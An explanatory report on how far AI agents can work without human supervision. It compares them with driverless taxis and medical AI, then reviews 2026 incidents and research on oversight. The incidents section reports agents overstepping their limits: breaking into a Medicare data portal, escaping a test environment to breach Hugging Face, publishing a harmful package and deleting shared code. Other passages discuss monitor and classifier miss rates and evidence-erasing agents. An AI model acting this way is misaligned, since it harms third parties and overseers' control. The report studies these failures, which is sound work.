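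Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly, or differently, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, as it often does in law, medicine and finance. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a lawyer checking a contract the agent drafted for omissions may have to read all of it, and perhaps the earlier agreements too, in which case the agent saves much of the writing but little of the checking.

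When agents produce work faster, people also have more to check. If a team's agents raise its output from 10 code changes a day to 30, and each change takes half an hour to review, review time grows from 5 hours a day to 15. The team can hire more reviewers, leave finished changes waiting, or read each one less carefully. If it leaves them waiting, the extra code brings little benefit, because the team can't use changes faster than reviewers check them.

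Mathematicians have already faced a sudden load of AI results to check. OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that AI companies could face a similar burden as agents propose more improvements than people can easily test. Automatic checking can relieve some of this burden, as formal proofs do in mathematics, but few businesses can state their requirements precisely enough for a computer to prove that the work meets them.

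People are also not spending less time with coding agents as the agents improve. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, half a normal working week, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Some of that time may be spent waiting, but so many hours would be unlikely if most users assigned a task and left.

### Need, habit and product defaults

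A person may take part in an agent's work because the agent would otherwise fail, because they are used to checking, or because the software prompts them to. All three cases are recorded in the logs as human involvement, but only the first shows that the agent needs a person.

New Claude Code users kept at least some approvals in about 80 percent of their sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the default settings push them towards this. If the company released the same agent with approvals off by default, the share would probably drop at once. Some approvals do little good, since a person who has to grant hundreds of them may stop reading them.

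The effect of habit is harder to isolate. Experienced users run Claude Code without approvals about twice as often as newcomers, even though both groups can use much the same models. Perhaps newcomers check too much, experienced users check too little, or the two groups do different work. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how many errors each group let through and how much harm those errors did. This is difficult to measure because users may discover an error months later and never report the session that caused it.

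The evidence that an agent needed a person is strongest when the person supplies something the agent could not have found. For example, a researcher might tell the agent that a dataset is mislabelled when nobody had recorded this. The evidence is weaker when the researcher stops the agent ten minutes into a wrong approach, because the agent might have abandoned that approach by itself a few minutes later.

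A company could measure how often people need to interrupt an agent when the work is easy to undo. When someone tried to interrupt, the software could sometimes let the agent continue on a separate copy while the person corrected the original. The interruptions were mostly unnecessary if the copy usually turned out as good as the corrected original, and justified if it usually failed. This would work for code in a test environment but not for a customer's refund, because the agent can't send real money on a separate copy.

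## Driverless cars and medical AI: past forecasts and actual deployment

Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so few forecasts about leaving them unsupervised have reached their target dates. Companies and researchers began making such forecasts for driverless cars and medical AI in the mid-2010s, and many of the dates they named have passed.

### What Level 4 means

Engineers grade self-driving vehicles on a scale defined in *J3016* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures under those conditions, so nobody has to be ready to take over. If it can't continue, it brings the vehicle to a "minimal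 risk condition", such as a stop on the shoulder. A Level 5 system isn't limited to set conditions and can drive wherever a typical driver could.

The conditions in which a system is designed to drive, called its operational design domain, can be very narrow. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. The level therefore indicates who is responsible for the driving, but how much driving that covers depends on the domain. The manufacturer decides both the level and the domain.

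### What companies forecast

Several companies gave dates for driverless services, and the table sets five of them beside later events.

| Company | Year of forecast | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Its self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides from 2022, a halt after a serious accident in 2023, and withdrawal in 2024 |
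| Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars for its fleet within about two years | Roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Tesla | 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee aboard |
| Aurora | 2021 | Driverless trucks hauling freight by the end of 2023 | First commercial driverless trips in May 2025 |

Companies that need investors have a reason to name early dates, so the table probably makes informed opinion look less accurate than it was. The optimists were also nearly right about when driverless taxis would first appear. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix in October 2020.

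The forecasts were much further off on how quickly the service would spread. Six years after the Phoenix opening, Waymo had a fifth of the cars it had planned in 2018. It now aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to people familiar with the plans (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

### How far the industry's dates moved

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the autonomous-vehicle industry every two years since 2021. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the first survey, which covered 75 executives at car, transport and software companies. The table also includes later results from *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and *Where to next?*.

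| | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028 to 2031 | 2032 |
| Level 4 driving in private cars | 2024 or 2025, on highways | 2030, in cities | 2032, in cities |

Across all uses, the expected dates moved back by two to three years between the first two surveys and by another one to two years between the second and third, a total delay of three to five years over a four-year period. In both 2021 and 2025, respondents thought large-scale driverless taxis were at least five years away.

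The figures are inexact. In 2023 McKinsey published 2030 as the date for driverless taxis, but its third report lists the 2023 answer as 2029 and counts a one-year delay. The surveys also don't define "large scale", and the respondents may have changed between rounds.

The reasons for delay changed too. In 2021 and 2023, about 60 percent of respondents named regulation as the biggest obstacle. By 2025, high cost came first, and regulation and liability ranked in the middle. McKinsey takes this as a sign that the industry is moving from development to deployment, because companies learn the full cost of handling rare situations and testing safety only when they try to launch.

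These surveys erred in the opposite direction from most of the AI forecasts described earlier. Panels have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, and AI researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence earlier between surveys, while people in the vehicle industry kept moving their dates later. A benchmark score depends only on what a system can do, whereas driverless taxis at scale also depend on factories, permits, customers and proof of safety. One industry is too little evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to correct every AI forecast in the same direction.

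### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

Waymo's cars carry passengers with no employee aboard. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities where the public could use them in September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and repeats Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each: more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. The two California areas therefore have more than half the fleet. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

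California publishes the most detailed records. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier. However, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and total rides from July to September were 3 percent below the previous quarter. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

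In China, driverless taxis give more than 250,000 rides a week, by McKinsey's count.

Tesla's record shows how loosely companies use the word "autonomous". In March 2026, Tesla told a US senator that it had run a "fully autonomous" taxi service in Austin since June 2025, although the service began with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that by 3 September Tesla had logged more than a million miles with no safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Waymo about 200 million miles ahead.

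Trucks are further behind. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Under SAE International's definition, such a trip is still driverless if the observer does none of the driving and has no duty to take over. According to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 and had agreed to supply 500 trucks to one freight carrier. A manufacturing partner aims to be building Aurora's second-generation trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

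Aurora's competitor Kodiak started in the easiest conditions, hauling sand without drivers on private roads in a Texas oilfield. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that in September the company put its safety case for long-haul highway trips at 93 percent complete and planned to launch by the end of the year. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to run.

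### Permits

California requires permission from two agencies before a company can sell driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers without a driver. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, up from five in its earlier filings. Tesla started its San Francisco Bay Area service in 2025 with an employee driving, because it had no permit to carry passengers without a driver.

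Texas let companies run driverless vehicles without a special permit until 2026, when it began to require a state authorisation. This helps explain why Tesla and Aurora started there. California issued its first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, only in August 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the new rules repealed. Driverless trucks can therefore arrive years apart in two states with access to the same technology.

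### How a car asks for help

SAE International defines remote assistance as a person giving information or advice to a car that does all the driving. In its example, a Level 4 taxi detects an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over, so it stops and contacts a person in an operations centre. The person looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car that it can go on. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance.

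A Waymo car requests help when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could proceed by itself. Software sends the request to a human helper trained in that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle. The helper answers within seconds and is then free to take other requests. While waiting for an answer, the car keeps driving or stays safely stopped, and it usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. It checks any suggested path against its sensor data and can delay or reject it, for example if a cyclist is approaching.

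Companies give their helpers different powers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), sent to Senator Edward Markey, states that Aurora's helpers can only advise, and that a truck that gets no reply will pull off the freeway. Tesla's letter to Markey states that its helpers can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo's letter describes a tool that would let a helper prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. May Mobility's helpers approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes outside its usual behaviour, so they are humans in the loop for those manoeuvres.

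Waymo needs few people to help its driverless cars. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. The company was then providing over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 helpers on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

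Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need remote assistance, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. However, Hubbard found in California's records that Waymo's cars there had 161,824 remote-assistance stops from July to September, or one every 206 miles. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so if stops are equally likely on every mile, about 2 percent of rides would include one.

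At that rate, the February fleet would give each of the 70 helpers fewer than two stops an hour. Waymo may need spare staff for busy periods, but the low number also suggests that the records leave out many requests, such as those the car resolves without stopping.

### Is a driverless taxi fully autonomous?

Level 4 is a weaker condition than fully autonomous deployment, because people may help the vehicle finish its trip. Most of Waymo's rides seem to involve no request for help, and on those rides nobody approves, watches or corrects the driving. The service as a whole still falls short of the strict definition, since people help its cars more than once a minute in California alone and Waymo regularly audits the helpers' answers. At Zoox, another driverless taxi company, helpers also monitor the fleet, so they are humans on the loop even when there are no requests for help.

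Markey's office argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies reply that their cars are safe without it, because a car that loses its connection can pull over. Both can be right, since a car that can avoid a crash on its own may still need a person's help to finish the trip.

Driverless cars' dependence on human helpers is most obvious when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm, and so many asked at once that the replies were delayed. Some cars sat in the road and added to the congestion. An average of 43 cars per helper is workable only if the cars need help at different times.

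Helpers can also make the driving worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a helper gave the car incorrect information. The car can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the error.

Waymo has little financial reason to eliminate the remaining human help, because doing so would save less than two minutes of pay per ride, whereas replacing a driver saves the wage for the whole trip. Imas argues that firms gain most from automating the final human task, but this requires that a whole wage depend on that task. Where one person already serves dozens of machines, human help costs little per machine and could last for a long time.

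### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Ten years later, radiologists are still in short supply. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55 percent more than in 2016, even though it used AI widely. Its radiologists use the software to measure organs, sharpen images and flag urgent scans.

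The forecast was partly about capability, and AI did match specialists on some narrow image-reading tasks within a few years. The mistake was to treat reading images as the whole job. Dhanoa and colleagues, who timed radiologists at Vancouver hospitals, found in 2013 that they spent only a little over a third of their time interpreting images. The rest included advising other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures. If AI had made the reading instant, each radiologist could have handled about 1.6 times as many patients, and the growing demand for scans could absorb much of the extra capacity.

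Hospitals also have a financial reason to keep doctors reading scans. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays a separate fee for a physician's interpretation of a scan, so a hospital that let software sign the report would lose that income.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that the 2016 statement had been too broad and was meant to cover only image analysis. Hinton still thought it was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and now expected radiologists working with AI to interpret most scans. However, not all experiments comparing doctors, AI and the two together find that the combination does best.

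### Medical systems that act without a clinician

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Nearly all are meant for use by a clinician who makes the decision, and the exceptions work within tight limits.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first medical AI to give a screening result without a doctor reading the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it specifies which camera clinics must use.

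The authorisation was based on a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics. The system detected about 87 percent of the patients with more than mild disease, missing roughly one in eight, and correctly cleared about 91 percent of the others. Such a test can still be a large improvement for patients who would otherwise have no eye test that year, and because the disease develops slowly, an annual test gives another chance to catch it.

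Use grew slowly after authorisation. Such tests had no specific billing code until 2021. Wu and colleagues searched a large database of US insurance claims and found about 15,000 uses of that code by mid-2023, five years after the authorisation. Not every test produces a claim, but that count is very small for a country with some 38 million people with diabetes.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a doctor. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal images but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so using it without a radiologist would have removed less than a tenth of the radiologists' work.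 It would also have wrongly cleared about ten abnormal images, although radiologists' original reports had missed far more.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The state had to suspend some of its own rules to allow this, so the permission applies only in Utah and only to the pilot. If doctors keep checking samples after the first 250, the renewals will not be autonomous in the strict sense.

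### Why some uses lose their supervisors sooner

The systems that run unattended do a small part of a profession's work. Waymo's cars stay within mapped areas, ChestLink reports only the clearest images, and Doctronic's software continues treatment that a doctor has already started. Each hands difficult cases to someone else or stops. Narrow limits let a company test most of the situations its system will encounter and deploy it years before it could automate the whole job.

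Their operators can also measure mistakes in a way that regulators accept, which for cars is usually crashes per mile. In its letter, Waymo reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, but the sample is large. Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does better. At their current rate, Waymo's cars in California drive that far in about two years, while Tesla's first million unsupervised miles provide almost no evidence about deaths. Older miles also become a little less relevant with each new version of the software.

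Liability is simpler when one company controls the whole service. Waymo runs its own fleet and cannot blame a driver. The maker of LumineticsCore accepted responsibility for its diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance, as Doctronic did for its renewals. A clinic can then use the system without being liable for errors its staff could not have caught.

Financial incentives can encourage or discourage replacing people with AI. A taxi company saves a driver's pay on every driverless trip, so it has a strong reason to remove the driver entirely. A hospital that would lose a fee by dropping its radiologist has a reason to keep one.

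### How far the comparison applies to software agents

An AI company can copy a software agent thousands of times in a day, while Waymo has to buy, equip, charge and clean every car. Once an agent is good enough to work alone, it could therefore spread much faster than driverless taxis have.

Waymo was delayed more by having to establish that its system worked in each new place, and to get permission to run it there, than by a shortage of cars. In 2018 it expected to have 20,000 cars within a few years, and a carmaker was ready to supply them. An AI agent faces a similar problem each time it moves to a new firm, where the software, unwritten rules and consequences of error are different. Even an exact copy of the agent needs new evidence that it is safe there. Tests in a replica of the firm's systems can provide some of this evidence faster than road tests can for cars, because a failed test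 in the replica hurts nobody.

Copies of an AI system also share its faults. When Waymo had a reason to keep its cars off freeways, it kept the whole fleet off them. A firm that has replaced its staff with a thousand copies of one agent may have nobody left to do the work while the developer fixes a serious flaw.

Private cars may be a better guide than driverless taxis to AI agents that firms buy and run themselves. A taxi operator chooses the streets, maintains the sensors and employs the people who assist the cars, but a carmaker has little control over how its customers use and maintain their cars. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 49 percent of respondents expected the mass market for private cars in 2035 to centre on advanced Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. Only 39 percent expected Level 3 or higher, down from 52 percent in 2023. Similarly, agents might first work unattended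 in services that their developer runs entirely and insures, and only later as general tools inside other companies.

Software work has no equivalent of crashes per mile. The checkout agent's repairs differ in size and in what they could break, and a fault may stay hidden for months. A firm can count failures far more easily on one repeated task, such as sorting refund requests, than on everything a programmer does.

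Stopping safely can be easier for an agent than for a car on a freeway, and sometimes harder. An agent that is unsure about a repair can leave the shop's live site untouched and ask for help, though this delays the repair. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. Before a firm lets an agent do that kind of job alone, it needs a way for the agent to stop safely, such as a way to undo every completed step.

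## Incidents, human supervision and legal requirements

An agent that can't finish a task safely should stop and ask for help. In several incidents in 2026, agents instead went further than anyone had asked, and people sometimes found out only months later.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

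OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

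In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. People had missed an earlier chance to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the people on call decided the test could continue. Fortune (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected, and only afterwards learned that its own agents were responsible.

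OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another model stopped its attack once it realised its surroundings were real, though it usually carried on when the researchers reran the exercise from earlier points. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning about the evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

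Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The fourth dated from January but was discovered only in August. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until people could review them.

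In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic notified all of those agencies. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

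Agents also overstep in everyday programming. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted shared copies of some code because it misread an instruction. In a similar example adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old working copies of a program), and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. An agent could make this mistake even if it were competent at deleting files.

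### What the training pause slowed

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how the July incident affected its work. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

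On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions clearly slowed work on Astra, but most of the computing power it lost went to other research, and one week of figures isn't enough to tell how much progress the company lost.

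OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule was in place, the on-call staff let the test continue.

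In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company expected to need further pauses as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Both pauses affected models in training, so neither shows how long an ordinary firm would suspend an agent it already relied on.

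### Why incident reports give no rates

Calculating a rate of misbehavior requires counting the times an agent could have misbehaved as well as the times it did. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in its first scan, which covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. All four incidents together involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in a later, wider search. That search covered 481 million transcripts, including many from runs that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk from an agent that repairs a shop's checkout page.

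Companies also decide what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system in September and came with six reports covering the previous six months. A company that searches its records more thoroughly than a competitor will report more incidents, even if its agents behave no worse.

The list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its task and showed some deception. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled even a user who inspected them closely. No agent on the list managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on such a list.

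Many of the agents in the serious incidents also lacked the safeguards of released products, and some had instructions to attack a computer. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the incidents show that an agent can do harm for hours without anyone stopping it. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### How automation weakens its supervisors

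Keeping a person involved prevents harm only if that person notices problems and responds well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. She wrote that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate work because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators with the tasks that couldn't be automated and expect them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

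Operators who seldom do the work by hand get out of practice. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more skill than before. They also monitor poorly, because even a motivated person can't stay properly alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

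A study of colonoscopies gives some evidence that doctors become less skilled at working without AI once they regularly use it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI in some examinations. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients, or other changes at the centres, might explain part of the fall.

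A supervisor who still has the skill to catch a machine's mistakes may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing what they believed was an AI's answer. When that answer was right, the least experienced group classified about 80 percent of scans correctly and the most experienced about 82 percent. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 46 percent.

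Approval fatigue is a loss of attention caused by approving too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. At that rate, users interrupt their work about 14 times for every request they refuse. The figure doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

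In Claude Code's "auto mode", an AI classifier decides whether to allow the riskier actions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. All 52 had been refused by an employee or flagged later, so the test doesn't measure how the classifier handles dangerous actions that went unnoticed.

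If an agent took 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, the classifier would at those rates block about four of the dangerous actions and four of the harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would read about eight of the 1,000 but miss one dangerous action. In practice, an agent in auto mode is told to find a safer approach when an action is blocked, and a person is consulted only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

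### Approving each step or being able to intervene

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. In it, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, both of Hugging Face, and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they become less able to spot mistakes.

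The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Companies train models on people's responses, so if tired users approve poor work, later models may learn to produce more of it. Its remedies include pausing deliberately at important decisions, using displays that help returning supervisors understand what has happened, rotating supervisors before they tire, and having them regularly practice doing the work without AI. There is good evidence of the problems it describes in older kinds of automation, but much of its evidence on language models comes from chatbots and essay writing. There is less evidence about how months of supervising agents affect people, or how well the remedies work.

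In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic argued that people don't need to approve each step as long as they can intervene when it matters. Experienced users in the study approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. Anthropic argued that requiring approval of every action would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Intervening only when it matters addresses approval fatigue well, since a person who makes five decisions a day can think about each of them, but it does less to prevent the loss of skill, because someone who rarely intervenes gets little practice.

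The incidents show that intervention requires a monitor that detects the problem and a person who takes its warning seriously, as well as a way to stop the agent. Nobody could stop the Medicare breach, because nobody knew about it until weeks later. Before the Hugging Face attack, people received a warning in time but misjudged it. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

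Human supervision also requires enough time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, then gives staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour is short compared with Anthropic's runs of 10 hours or more, but the Medicare breach took place within about an hour, between 4 and 5 in the morning. For actions that quick, software has to block the agent first and let a person decide afterwards. Anthropic now has such software for its cybersecurity tests, which ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to leave its environment.

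### The case against building fully autonomous AI

Some researchers conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. A system that writes and runs its own code, beyond limits people have set in advance, could take harmful actions that nobody foresaw. They recommend agents with limited autonomy, under human control.

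Their example of the value of human judgement is a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People compared several warning systems and found the error. The break-even formula for review implies that when a mistake could start a nuclear war, keeping people involved is worthwhile even if they almost never find anything. The example is much weaker evidence for supervising an agent that sends meeting reminders, because its mistakes would do far less harm.

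In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) give 12 arguments for a similar position, including bias, deception and the chance that an AI replaces its assigned goal with one that endangers humanity. They reject any time limit on the ban because some of these risks would remain as AI improved. But they define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that repairs the checkout page unattended could fall outside this definition, because the shop gave it its objective.

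One objection is that autonomy is a poor measure of danger. An agent with complete freedom inside a sealed copy of the shop's software can't hurt anyone, while a simple program with access to customers' bank accounts could do serious damage. On this view, developers should limit what an agent can reach and let it work freely within those limits. The Anthropic incidents weaken this objection, because the company and its testing partner wrongly believed they had sealed the environment.

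A second objection is that a ban would sacrifice real benefits. Driverless taxis have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same areas, by Waymo's count, and automatic eye screening reaches patients who might otherwise go untested. Some writers support full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who proposed fully autonomous AI in 2023, and Riesen, who made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws would apply or how anyone would verify that the weapons reliably obeyed them.

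The hardest objection to Mitchell and Ghosh's argument comes from their own later paper. If supervising agents makes people worse at supervising, an agent with limited autonomy and a tired supervisor may be little safer than one with no supervisor. They answer that developers should design oversight around what people can do. This is reasonable, but the safety of their preferred alternative then depends on remedies that still need testing. Their case is strongest for agents that have broad access and can do irreversible harm, and weak for narrow systems whose errors people can count and reverse.

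### What the law requires

European law already requires human involvement in some decisions, but rarely at every step. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether someone qualifies for a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary training and authority.

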